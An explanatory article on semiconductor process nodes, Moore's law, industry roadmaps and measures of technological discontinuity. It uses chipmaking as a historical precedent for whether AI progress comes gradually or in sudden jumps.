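# Semiconductor process nodes as a precedent for discrete generations behind smooth trends

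## What a process node is and what counts as a jump

A semiconductor process node is one generation of the technology that companies use to manufacture computer chips. A new node arrives every two to three years and lets manufacturers fit more transistors into the same area of silicon. The generations are separate, in that a factory works on one node or on the next, but a plot of transistor density (transistors per unit of chip area) over several decades looks like a smooth exponential curve. Chipmaking is therefore a useful test case for studying when separate generations add up to a smooth trend and when they produce changes that competitors and governments experience as sudden.

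### How a chip is made

A chip is a set of electronic circuits on a small flat piece of silicon. Its working parts are transistors, tiny switches that turn a current on or off. A chip the size of a fingernail holds billions of them, according to *The building blocks of technology* by ASML, a Dutch company that builds machines for printing chip patterns. Manufacturers slice a cylinder of silicon into thin wafers, then build the transistors on each wafer layer by layer, adding and removing material.

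Light determines where the material goes. ASML's *Lithography principles* describes a lithography machine as essentially a projector. Light passes through a mask, which carries the blueprint for a layer, and the optics shrink the image and focus it onto a wafer with a light-sensitive surface. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints another copy. The smallest detail it can print depends mainly on the wavelength of the light and how tightly the optics focus it. ERT, a forum of European industrial companies, likens a shorter wavelength to a finer paintbrush. For years the best machines used a wavelength of 193 nanometres (a nanometre, nm, is a billionth of a metre, and a flu virus is about 100 nm across). The newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm.

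With finer patterns, more transistors fit on a chip. Because the chip's surface has two dimensions, halving both the width and the length of a transistor lets four fit where one did before.

### Moore's law

Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, estimated the rate of this progress in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). Putting more components on a simple chip makes each one cheaper, since the same silicon and package hold more of them. Past a certain point, defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. The number of components per chip that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965. Moore observed that this number had roughly doubled every year, saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, and projected 65,000 components by 1975. He had drawn his trend line through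 only five points, for the years 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

The forecast held up well, and ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, broke the growth down by cause. Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed a factor of about 20 since 1959 to larger chips and a factor of about 32 to finer lines and spaces. Together these account for a factor of 640, out of total growth of about 65,000. He credited the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant wasting less of the chip's surface. Finer printing, which process nodes track, had therefore supplied only five of the sixteen doublings. Moore thought the gains from cleverness were nearly exhausted, with perhaps another factor of four to come, and he expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

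People now use "Moore's law" to mean the slower rate, with the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years, or growing by 41% a year. Because the law counts transistors per chip, a manufacturer can keep up with it partly by making chips bigger. Transistor density is a better measure of a manufacturing process because it doesn't depend on chip size.

### What a node is

The definition of a node comes from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a shared forecast that chipmakers and their suppliers used to coordinate their plans. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) defines a node as a reduction to about 0.7 times the previous size, or 0.5 times over two nodes. Both figures refer to length. The area follows by multiplication:

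0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

A transistor that is 0.7 times as wide and 0.7 times as long takes up about half the area, so about twice as many fit on the same silicon. Advancing two nodes halves the length, quarters the area and quadruples the density. Each node label in the sequence 250, 180, 130, 90, 65, 45, 32, 22, 16 is roughly 0.7 times the one before it.

The definition fixes the size of a generation but not the interval between generations. If a new node arrives every two years, density doubles every two years, which matches Moore's 1975 rate without bigger chips. If it takes three years, so does the doubling. ITRS calculated that lengths shrink by 15.9% a year on the two-year cycle and 10.9% a year on the three-year cycle. It also acknowledged that manufacturers keep improving a process between nodes, so progress does not come only in jumps.

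### Why "5 nm" is not 5 nm

For about a quarter of a century, the number in a node's name gave two measurements. One was the metal half-pitch, which is half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next in the most tightly packed layer of wiring. The other was the length of the gate, the part of a transistor that controls the current. The two were nearly equal, so a single number indicated both how dense a chip was and how fast its transistors could switch.

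IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020), the successor to the ITRS, describes how node names stopped matching chip dimensions. In the second half of the 1990s, consumers wanted faster personal computers, and a shorter gate makes a faster transistor. Chipmakers began cutting gate length to 60% of its previous value each generation, while the wiring half-pitch kept shrinking to 70%. The two measurements no longer matched, and a few companies named nodes after their average, which was a smaller and more impressive number than the half-pitch. Some later used gate length alone. Eventually companies multiplied the previous node's name by 0.7, whatever the dimensions on the chip.

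In 2003 logic manufacturers announced "90 nm" production, though the half-pitch on their chips was 110 to 120 nm. After talking to the manufacturers, ITRS concluded that the 90 was an average of the half-pitch and the printed gate length. This is consistent with ITRS's own figure of 65 nm for the printed gate length that year, since the average of 65 and 115, the midpoint of the half-pitch range, is 90.

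By 2011 even that kind of reconstruction no longer worked. Samuel K. Moore reports in *The Node Is Nonsense* (*IEEE Spectrum*) that when Intel introduced its "22 nm" node that year, the transistors had gates 26 nm long and a half-pitch of 40 nm. The gap then widened. In 2020 the industry's newest chips had a metal pitch of 36 nm, and so a half-pitch of 18 nm. IEEE pointed out that this was the 18 nm generation by the old definition, although manufacturers were selling it as "5 nm".

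The manufacturers do not really dispute this. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, is the world's largest foundry (a maker of chips that other companies design). In *Moore's Law is not Dead* (2019), it put the gate of a typical modern transistor at about 20 nm. The same year, its head of research, Philip Wong, told a conference that node numbers had become just numbers, like the model numbers of cars, according to Cutress's live report, *Hot Chips 31 Keynote Day 2* (2019).

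The same node name can mean different densities at different companies. Intel's "10 nm" process is close in density to what TSMC and Samsung call "7 nm", as All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* notes. Comparing them by label therefore makes Intel look a generation further behind than it was. The names also don't show how much density improves from one node to the next. If labels were still lengths, going from 3 nm to 2 nm would multiply density by 2.25. TSMC's "2 nm" node, N2, which TSMC says entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025, is about 15% denser than N3E for a typical mix of circuits, according to company figures in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*. For A16, the next name in the series, TSMC promises at most 10% more density than N2P, a refined N2. Anyone who counts labels and assumes that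 each one doubles density will badly overestimate recent progress.

Transistor density is a better basis for comparing processes than the node name. Chips of the "7 nm" generation have about 100 million transistors per square millimetre. But density also depends on the type of circuit. The densest memory block on TSMC's "5 nm" process reached the equivalent of 286 million transistors per square millimetre, and ordinary logic on the same process is less dense. Comparing one company's memory density with another's logic density is therefore a poor way to tell which process is ahead.

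### Step, jump and surprise

Three things can make progress look sudden. A step is the gain from one generation to the next, whether or not anyone expected it. A jump, or discontinuity, is progress that arrives well ahead of the past trend. A surprise is a change that a particular observer did not expect.

A big step, a jump and a surprise can each occur without the others. A node that appears on schedule and doubles density is a big step but not a jump, because the trend already included a doubling at that date. It may still surprise someone who has never looked at a roadmap. A node that appears two years late will surprise nearly everyone who planned around it, but it is the opposite of a jump because it leaves density below the trend.

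The distinction matters to people who study AI because AI models also come in separate generations. A developer produces a new model through a training run, a single long computation, and any gain over the previous model arrives all at once. Researchers have long disagreed about whether AI will approach human-level ability gradually or suddenly, and the history of other technologies is one of the few sources of evidence. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, therefore began to collect historical cases. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives two reasons for the project: the answer affects which futures are plausible and which work is most useful now, and resolving a standing disagreement might be fruitful.

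The group needed a way to compare jumps in ships, bridges and explosives, and it chose to express them in time. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* takes the gain since the last record, works out how many years that gain would have taken at the earlier rate, and subtracts the years that actually passed. For an exponential trend such as transistor density, this comes to

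size of jump = (doubling time × number of doublings) − years elapsed

Suppose the best chips have 100 million transistors per square millimetre and density has been doubling every two years. Two years later, the trend would put density at 200 million. If a company ships a chip with 400 million by then, density has doubled twice, which is four years of progress in two, so the jump is two years. If the chip has 200 million, the jump is zero. If a chip with 200 million takes three years to arrive, the jump is minus one year because the industry is a year behind the trend.

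AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. These thresholds are very high for chips. Ten years is five doublings, so the company in the example would have to ship 6,400 million transistors per square millimetre when the trend called for 200 million. A hundred years is fifty doublings, a factor of about a thousand million million. In a field that improves by a per cent or two a year, a ten-year jump is a modest gain. The absence of ten-year jumps in a fast-moving technology is therefore weak evidence that nothing abrupt happened, and a two-year lead could easily be enough to decide which company gets the orders.

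Because the method subtracts the elapsed years, it records no discontinuity if a technology stands still for a century and then makes all of the expected progress in one day, as AI Impacts states. Steps of any size don't count as jumps if they keep to the trend. This is reasonable for testing whether the long-run trend was a good guide. It is less helpful to people who have to deal with the sudden change, for whom the size of the step and the cadence (the interval between generations) are more useful measures.

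The result also depends on the choice of baseline trend. The researchers at AI Impacts decided case by case whether past progress was linear or exponential and when the current trend began. They called a case "robust" only if it departed clearly from a well-established trend. When data are sparse or noisy, a point can be far above the best-fitting line without being very surprising.

### Three records of the same history

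Whether there was a jump depends on whose progress is plotted. AI Impacts tried to reconstruct the frontier, which is the best result anyone had achieved by a given date. The ITRS roadmap used a more conservative measure, in which a node reached production when a factory shipped more than 10,000 chips a month and a second company began production within three months. A company that moved ahead alone would not have changed the official date, so the ITRS record is bound to look somewhat smoother than the progress of individual companies.

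The record of a single company's products can be much rougher than the record of the frontier. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, abandoned its "7 nm" process in 2018, so its own record goes flat there, while TSMC, Samsung and Intel kept moving the frontier forward. A company that has been stuck for four years and then ships two nodes' worth of improvement at once shows a large step in its own record, but the frontier does not move if its rivals got there earlier.

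The third record is what a customer or a regulator sees, which depends on when they look. If a new node arrives every two years and doubles density, someone who replaces their phone every four years gets a fourfold increase in a single purchase and never encounters the generation in between. Similarly, a regulator who learns what a foreign manufacturer can do only when its product goes on sale sees several years of engineering progress at once.

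## The regular node cadence from the 1990s to the 2010s

From the 1970s to the mid-1990s, a new node arrived about every three years, and from then until 2014, about every two. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) links the three-year interval to DRAM, the standard computer main memory. DRAM was the industry's highest-volume product, and its makers usually adopted new manufacturing technology first. Each generation of memory chip held four times as many bits as the last. When the interval shortened in the mid-1990s, microprocessors began to join DRAM as the first products made with new technology.

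### The nodes and their dates

*Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, Kyu's study of the industry's planning documents, gives the microprocessor dates below. The "label" column is the square of the ratio of the old node name to the new one, which would be the density gain if the names were still lengths. The last column is based on the average silicon area per transistor on Intel's chips, which Flamm read off a graph of figures that Intel gave its shareholders in 2015.

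| Node | Date (Kyu) | Months since last node | Density gain by label | Density gain on Intel's chips (Flamm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | March 1995 | | | |
| 250 nm | January 1998 | 34 | 2.0 | |
| 180 nm | October 1999 | 21 | 1.9 | |
| 130 nm | July 2001 | 21 | 1.9 | |
| 90 nm | May 2004 | 34 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 65 nm | January 2006 | 20 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 45 nm | November 2008 | 34 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
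| 32 nm | March 2010 | 16 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 22 nm | April 2012 | 25 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 14 nm | mid-2015 | about 37 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Nine new nodes came in about twenty years, or one every 2.2 years on average. The intervals ranged from 16 months to about 37, so the cadence was regular mainly because short and long intervals averaged out. Flamm's dates look far more even. Working from Intel's product database, he dates the company's first 130 nm product to 2002, with a new node exactly every two years after that, up to 14 nm in 2014. Part of the difference probably comes from rounding to whole years, and part from the choice of which product counts as the first.

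The ITRS roadmap also had trouble dating memory-chip nodes. Its 2001 edition used a two-year cycle: 350 nm in 1995, 250 nm in 1997, 180 nm in 1999 and 130 nm in 2001. In 2003, memory makers supplied dates for customer-approved production, which put every node after 350 nm a year later. At this pace, a one-year error is half a generation, so an apparent jump of less than a year in this record is weak evidence of a real one.

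Going by the node names, density should have doubled at almost every step, but Intel's average density rose by a factor of only 1.6 per node from 130 nm to 22 nm, mainly because the wiring in increasingly complex processors took up more room. At that rate, with a node every two years, density takes 2.9 years to double. The reported ratio was the same for all five steps, which Flamm finds puzzling. He suspects that Intel reported a long-run trend instead of averages from its factories, which would make progress look smoother than it was.

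In *Moore's Law, past and future*, Richard Jones calculates the smallest area a transistor can occupy by multiplying the smallest distance between wires by the distance from one transistor's gate to the next. On this measure, density doubled every 2.2 years across the five nodes from 350 nm to 90 nm, which he dates from 1994 to 2002. It therefore rose about 12 times over those eight years, or about 1.9 times on average at each of the four steps. Density grew slightly more slowly over the next three generations, up to 2009. Jones's figures are higher than Intel's partly because his describe the tightest packing a process allows, while Intel's describe what its designers achieved across a whole chip.

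### Why the generations came so evenly

Before a factory can run a new node, the lithography machines, light-sensitive coatings, etching tools, measuring instruments and design software all have to work at the new dimensions. A toolmaker that is ready two years early has no customers, and a late one delays everyone else, so chipmakers and their suppliers needed to agree on dates and know years ahead what the tools would have to do.

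In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM worked out that shrinking a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor changes density, speed and power consumption by predictable amounts. Because each node shrank dimensions to 0.7 of their previous size, engineers could use these relationships to write down many of the requirements for a generation before anyone knew how to build it.

The agreement on dates came out of a trade fight with Japan, to which US chipmakers lost ground in the 1980s. In 1987, fourteen of them joined the US government in founding SEMATECH, a research consortium. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, sponsored a first technology roadmap in 1992, followed by the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS) in 1994 and 1997. In 1998 the association invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to take part, and the NTRS became the International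 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS).

Each edition covered the next 15 years, or five generations at three years each. Groups of specialists broke the headline numbers down into requirements for lithography, wiring, packaging and other areas. They coloured an entry white if manufacturers already had a solution, yellow if they knew of one, and red if they knew of none. Engineers called a row of red entries the "redbrick wall". Under the plan, companies were to handle the nearest two generations, while universities, government laboratories and consortia were to lead work on the most distant one.

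Kyu follows one requirement, the area of a DRAM memory cell, through successive editions. In 2001 the red wall was twelve years away. Researchers had a solution by 2007, and the industry was past the wall by 2013, with little time to spare. The early warning mattered because such breakthroughs typically took 12 to 15 years to go from first research to mass production.

The pressure to keep up with the roadmap had to come from the market, because the roadmap was not binding, had no research budget and assigned no tasks. In Flamm's simplified account of the period before 1995, each node halves the cost of making a transistor, so a company one node behind pays twice as much for the same circuit as an otherwise equal rival. ITRS reported in 2003 that companies often treated its numbers as targets to reach ahead of schedule, which kept making the roadmap out of date.

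In *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues*, Gargini (2023), a former director of technology strategy at Intel, recalls that by the early 1980s the timing of DRAM generations had become so predictable that companies around the world introduced very similar chips within a few months of one another. Success then depended on cheap and reliable manufacturing, not just on keeping to the schedule. Japanese factories were better at this. By 1985 Japanese companies made 92% of the DRAM sold in the United States, and Intel left the business.

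To catch up, Intel set itself a two-year cycle in 1989, while most of the industry was still on a three-year one, so that it could gain about a year on its rivals with every node. Its factories copied each process from the development team without changing anything, which cut about a year from the cycle but made its wafers more expensive than its competitors'.

Flamm compares launch dates and finds Intel two years behind the memory makers in 1989, three in 1991, one in 1995 and level with them at 250 nm in 1997. Gargini puts the 1989 gap at four years and says Intel lagged in process technology throughout the 1990s. Yet Intel became the world's largest chip company by revenue in 1993, which Gargini attributes more to the faster launch of new processors than to the faster nodes. A company that dominated its product, as Intel did with processors for personal computers, could evidently survive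 a late node, but being late was much more dangerous for companies selling standard memory chips.

Intel later made the cycle part of its marketing as the "tick-tock" model, which it named in 2007. A "tick" moved an existing processor design to a new node, and a year later a "tock" introduced a new design on the same process. Changing one thing at a time makes faults easier to trace. The alternation also gave computer makers something new to sell every year, although the node changed only every second year. Intel acknowledged the end of tick-tock in its 2016 annual report, after its next node was delayed.

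### What filled the gaps

The roadmap's annual figures are weak evidence of steady progress between nodes. The 2003 edition lists a DRAM half-pitch of 100 nm for 2003, then 90, 80, 70 and 65 nm for the following four years. But the ITRS update of 2000 states that its annual values came from arithmetic interpolation, which shows gradual change between two nodes whether or not any occurred. What manufacturers did to a process after launching it is better evidence.

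Some of them sold half-nodes, modest shrinks between two full nodes that were usually small enough for customers to reuse much of an existing design. The "28 nm" process falls between 32 and 22 nm, and its label implies about 1.3 times the density of 32 nm. Nvidia and AMD, which design graphics processors and pay foundries to make them, launched 28 nm chips in 2011. Chip designers complained that the next node, 20/22 nm, had made transistors more expensive. Nvidia and AMD skipped it and moved to 14/16 nm in 2016, so their products advanced in larger, less frequent steps than the available processes.

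Engineers also found tighter layouts that needed no finer printing. The area of a DRAM cell equals the square of the half-pitch times a factor that depends on how compactly designers arrange the parts. In the 2003 roadmap, this factor was due to fall from 8 in 2004 to 7.5 in 2005, 7 in 2006 and 6 in 2008. Going from 8 to 6 fits a third more cells into the same area at the same half-pitch. Planners had originally expected to reach 6 in 2003, so layout improvements could be late too.

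Improvements in yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, smoothed the record of cost and supply, while half-nodes and tighter layouts smoothed the record of density. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) describes a learning curve in which a factory makes many defective chips at first and fewer as its staff gain experience. If yield rises from 40% to 80% and a wafer still costs the same to process, each wafer produces twice as many working chips at half the cost per chip. That saving is as large as the saving from a whole node in the simplified model, but it doesn't appear in a plot of density because the transistors are no smaller.

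### What the evenness cost

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated that the research effort required to keep density doubling rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip equipment, using patents to estimate the semiconductor share at companies that also had many other businesses. They then divided the total by the average wage of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers it could have hired.

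The economists define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. They assume constant growth of 35% a year, which is the 41% of Moore's law expressed in continuous compounding. If growth stays constant while the number of researchers rises by a factor of 18, research productivity falls by the same factor, or 6.8% a year. The published version in the *American Economic Review* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) kept the figure.

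The estimate of an 18-fold rise in research depends on what counts as relevant research. Narrower and broader definitions for the whole industry give increases of 8 to 26 times. Counting Intel alone gives 347 times, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they would overstate the increase if they had missed spending in the early years. Even an eightfold rise is large, however, and any slowdown in Moore's law before 2014 would make the fall in research productivity steeper.

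Factories became more expensive as well. Gargini says a fully equipped plant cost $600 million to $800 million in the 1990s and more than $2 billion by 2002 or 2003. Kyu puts the figure at $14 billion in 2015. Companies with about $1 billion in annual revenue could no longer afford their own leading-edge plant, and many turned to foundries. The frontier therefore advanced at a steady pace while the companies trying to stay on it went through a great deal of upheaval.

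Intel's cost of processing a given area of silicon rose about 2.5 times between 130 nm and 14 nm. In earlier decades, manufacturers had offset such increases by moving to larger wafers, which yield more chips per pass through the machines. They last did so around 2002, and the next move, expected at 22 nm, never happened. The cost of a transistor still fell, to about 11% of its level at 130 nm, because its area shrank faster than the cost of the silicon rose.

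### Was Moore's law self-fulfilling?

Richard Jones calls Moore's law an organising principle for the industry and its suppliers, and therefore a self-fulfilling prophecy. The claim is hard to check because the trend would look the same whether Moore's law was an accurate forecast or a target that everyone met. If Moore and his successors were only forecasting, chips would have improved at the same pace without their predictions. If companies were meeting a target, one would expect results to cluster around the published dates, the pace to respond when the target changes, and effort to rise as the work gets harder.

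Nodes arrived earlier than the 1994 roadmap had planned. That edition assumed a three-year cycle, with 180 nm in 2001, 130 nm in 2004, 100 nm in 2007 and 70 nm in 2010. By Kyu's dates, microprocessors reached 180 nm in 1999, 130 nm in 2001, 90 nm in 2004 and 65 nm at the start of 2006. The planners kept revising their dates. They moved 180 nm forward to 1999 and then, in the 2000 update, moved 130 nm from 2002 to 2001, while still expecting the three-year cycle to return soon. In these years the roadmap was following the industry at least as much as leading it. Supporters of the target theory can fairly reply that companies were racing to beat the schedule, as ITRS described, but the theory would then have fitted both early and punctual results.

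Some of the apparent earliness comes from the names. Intel's "22 nm" chips of 2012 came four years before the 2003 roadmap scheduled a 22 nm half-pitch, but their actual half-pitch was 40 nm. That was within about 5% of the 42 nm the same roadmap had forecast for processor wiring in 2012. The roadmap also forecast that the gates of fast processors would be 14 nm long that year, but Intel's were 26 nm, nearly twice as long. Both forecasts came from the same committee and appeared in the same table, read by the same companies, so publishing a target was clearly not enough to make it happen.

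Flamm thinks that coordination through the roadmaps apparently sped up the cycle in the 1990s. The timing is suggestive, since the first roadmap appeared in 1992 and the two-year cycle a few years later. But Intel had chosen a two-year cycle in 1989, before there was any roadmap, and the 1994 edition did not ask for a two-year cycle. The earlier three-year cycle had also lasted about two decades without a shared document. It seems more likely that a few companies drove the faster pace and that the roadmap helped suppliers keep up with them. Kyu, who set out to measure the roadmaps' effect, found only circumstantial evidence and concluded that cause and effect remain difficult to demonstrate.

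The best evidence for the target theory is that research effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed roughly the same. This is much easier to explain if companies were spending whatever the next doubling required than if nobody was adjusting effort to hold the rate. However, Bloom and colleagues assumed a constant growth rate instead of measuring it year by year, so their calculation cannot show how closely spending responded to any shortfall. They also suggest that causation could partly run the other way, with the rapid expansion of research itself using up the easier ideas.

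The roadmap's planners changed their targets when the work proved too hard. They slowed their schedule for the DRAM cell in 2003 and 2005, sped it up in 2007 and 2009 after a breakthrough, and slowed it again from 2011. The two-year cycle of nodes ended with 14 nm, although the industry had good reason to want it to continue. Flamm reports that Intel and other companies left the ITRS around 2012, and Kyu dates the end of the ITRS to 2015, so the coordination and the two-year cycle ended at about the same time. The timing doesn't show which caused the other, since companies have little reason to maintain a schedule they no longer expect to meet. A shared expectation could probably hold the industry to a pace that physics allowed and customers would pay for, but it could not preserve that pace once either condition failed.

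## How separate steps add up to a smooth trend

Even if every node had arrived exactly on schedule, density would have stayed flat for two years and then doubled on the day a new process went into production. A chart of such a record over several decades still looks like a smooth curve, partly because of the chart's scale and partly because most records combine several companies, machines of several ages and many small improvements.

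### The staircase on a logarithmic scale

People usually plot density on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. A doubling from 512 to 1,024 takes up no more height than a doubling from 1 to 2. Suppose a company releases a node every two years and each node doubles density. Starting from 1, its density after t years is

density = 2^(number of releases so far)

and the line through its release points is

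trend = 2^(t/2)

Suppose a company releases a new node every two years, and each node doubles transistor density. A smooth trend line drawn through the releases keeps rising between them, while the company's density stays the same. Just before the next release, the line is ahead by almost a factor of two, or two years of progress, and the new node then closes the gap. After ten nodes, density is up 1,024 times, but the gap still never exceeds a factor of two. On a logarithmic chart of the whole history, each step takes up a tenth of the height after ten nodes and a twentieth after twenty, so the steps look smaller even though each is still a doubling.

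On a linear scale, the same record does not look smooth, because the tenth node adds 512 units of density, one more than the first nine nodes combined.

The size of the gap depends on the size of the steps, not on the slope of the trend. If the company released a node every four years and quadrupled density each time, its release points would lie on the same line, but between releases it would fall behind that line by up to a factor of four. A good straight-line fit over several decades is therefore poor evidence that the steps were small.

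Flamm's figures for Intel rule out very large jumps. The largest gain per node was 2.1-fold, while a jump ten years ahead of the trend within one two-year interval would take six doublings, a 64-fold gain.

### Rivals who release in turn

This example adds a rival. Companies A and B both double density every two years, but A releases in even years and B in odd years. The table gives densities relative to A's in year 0. The last two columns show what happens if A misses its release in year 2 and catches up in year 4.

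| Year | Trend | A | B | A with a missed release | Frontier with A's missed release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 2 | 2.83 | 1 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.83 | 4 | 4 |

When both companies are on schedule, each release puts its maker ahead by a factor of 1.41 (the square root of 2), and the lead changes hands every year. The frontier rises by a factor of 1.41 each year and is never further than that below the trend line, although each company is at times up to a factor of two below it. Four evenly spaced companies would reduce the frontier's steps to a factor of 1.19.

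If A misses its release, B's lead grows to a factor of 2.83 in year 3. The frontier falls behind trend for a year and then returns to it. A plot of only the frontier would show a flat stretch of two years instead of the usual one, while A's customers would be buying chips about a third as dense as B's. Intel's 10 nm node later became the best-known real case of a missed release.

This smoothing works only if companies launch at different times and their delays are independent. DRAM makers in the early 1980s launched similar chips within a few months of one another, so the frontier moved in full steps. Companies that buy the same lithography machines will also all be late if the machines are. The roadmaps that helped the industry keep to a schedule may therefore have made the frontier a little more step-like between nodes.

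### Old machines and small improvements

Most large users own machines of several ages. Suppose a data centre replaces a quarter of its machines every year, and a new generation with twice the performance comes out every two years. Just after a release, a quarter of the machines belong to the new generation, half to the one before and a quarter to the one before that. If a new machine's performance is 4, the average is (4 + 2 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 2.25. A year later the average is 3, and the year after that, when the next generation is out, it is 4.5. The average rises by a third in the first year and by half in the second, while the performance of the newest machine on the market stays the same in the first year and doubles in the second. If the owner replaces a few machines every week, the average rises without steps, and a new generation only makes it rise faster.

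Gradual replacement smooths out steps of ordinary size but would not smooth out a huge one. If the quarter of the stock replaced in a year were 64 times as good as the rest, the average would rise nearly 17-fold that year.

Each node also combines many separate improvements in printing, materials and layout. A hundred improvements of 0.35% each multiply to a 1.42-fold gain, about a year's progress under Moore's law. If the improvements are independent, and their sizes typically vary by as much as the average improvement, the year's total varies by only about 10% because larger and smaller improvements largely offset each other. With four big improvements instead, it would vary by about 50%. How smooth a technology's progress looks therefore depends partly on its lumpiness, the degree to which the total comes from a few large advances.

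Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks innovation is rarely lumpy. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he cites a large research literature which finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small innovations, though he grants exceptions such as nuclear weapons. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he recalled a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps were a small fraction of the total. He argued that this is to be expected because a big idea usually needs many small matching ideas before it works well, and these spread its effect over time.

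Hanson proposed a way to test whether one field is lumpier than others, as many people suspect of machine learning. Larger advances should attract more citations, so citations in a lumpier field should be more unequal. In most disciplines, citations follow the same distribution once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson expected recent machine learning to follow it too, but said a deviation could change his mind.

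Nearly every field shares the same curve, which has two possible explanations. The fields may be equally lumpy, or citations may be a poor measure of lumpiness. Hanson recognized that if citations depend on an advance's rank within its field, every field will produce the same curve, however large its biggest advances are. He thought this unlikely, but he suggested comparing the value of patents as a more direct test, which does seem better.

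He was also unmoved by single spectacular results, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. He argued that one large earthquake should hardly change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, although two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence.

### How far from the line is surprising

Real records have late nodes, lucky years and bad data, so some departures from the line are normal. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large they usually are. They model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

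y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the logarithm of cost in year t, the drift μ is the average yearly change, and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. The more familiar method fits one straight line to all the data and treats each deviation as temporary, so costs should return to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, the effect of each shock is permanent, so the next forecast starts from the last data point. On average, this gave more accurate forecasts than the straight line, especially over short periods.

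To forecast τ years ahead, one takes the latest point and adds τ times the drift, estimated from the last m yearly changes. The expected squared error is approximately

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from misestimating the drift, which adds to the error with every year of extrapolation. Estimating K as well widens the error further when m is small.

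Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies whose costs were falling, from transistors to beer. From each past date, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the five most recent yearly changes, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. Shocks tended to persist, and the best match came from a version of the model in which 63% of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change.

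The model lets us calculate how surprising a jump of a given length would be. If n years of progress arrive within a single year, the jump equals n times the drift, and dividing by K gives its size in standard deviations. The table uses the paper's estimates for four technologies and ignores the small error in the drift.

| Technology | Drift per year | K | Two-year jump, in standard deviations | Ten-year jump, in standard deviations |
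|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 4.2 | 21 |
| DRAM | −0.45 | 0.38 | 2.4 | 12 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

If the shocks follow a normal distribution, aluminium should get two years or more ahead of its trend in about one year out of three, and DRAM in about one year out of a hundred. For transistors, a two-year jump would be extraordinary, but AI Impacts requires a ten-year jump for a substantial discontinuity.

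A given lead over a forecast is less remarkable when the forecast covers a longer period. For a ten-year forecast of transistor cost, based on 37 past changes and including the carry-over, two standard deviations equal a factor of about ten, or four and a half years of progress. A company three years ahead of a ten-year-old forecast has therefore not necessarily seen a jump.

Technologies that improve faster usually have noisier costs. Across the 53 technologies, the noise, K, is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. This formula gives 0.40 for transistors, well above the actual 0.24, while DRAM is close to the fitted line. Transistor costs were therefore steadier than their rate of improvement alone would suggest. The industry's coordination may be the reason, but one technology isn't enough evidence to tell, and cost also reflects yield and market conditions.

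The more extreme numbers in the table are less reliable, because anything beyond about three standard deviations depends more on the assumed shape of the distribution than on the data. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of unusually frequent large shocks, but most of their series were only 15 to 20 years long, and they acknowledge that trends occasionally break.

Simple extrapolation has held up well since then. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, still count it as one of the two best statistical methods for forecasting average costs, after tests on about 60 technologies. The other is Wright's law, which relates cost to a technology's cumulative deployment. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such methods, describes a case where another model did better for chips. Zhang and colleagues used processor transistor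 counts from 1970 to 2014 to forecast the next four years, and a Lotka–Volterra model, which ecologists use for competing species, was more accurate than Moore's law.

A smooth total can also change direction without any shock. Baumgärtner and Farmer point out that wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, while the other costs of building a wind farm haven't fallen at all. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total, so they expect the total to flatten out.

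### How often technologies jump

To find out how common jumps are, AI Impacts collected about ninety suggested examples of abrupt progress from Facebook, Quora and other places, and offered a bounty for more. The researchers found data for 38 trends in about 21 areas. Like Farmer and Lafond, they calculated the average rate of progress between two end points, but they had no equivalent of K and used their judgement to decide which jumps were clear.

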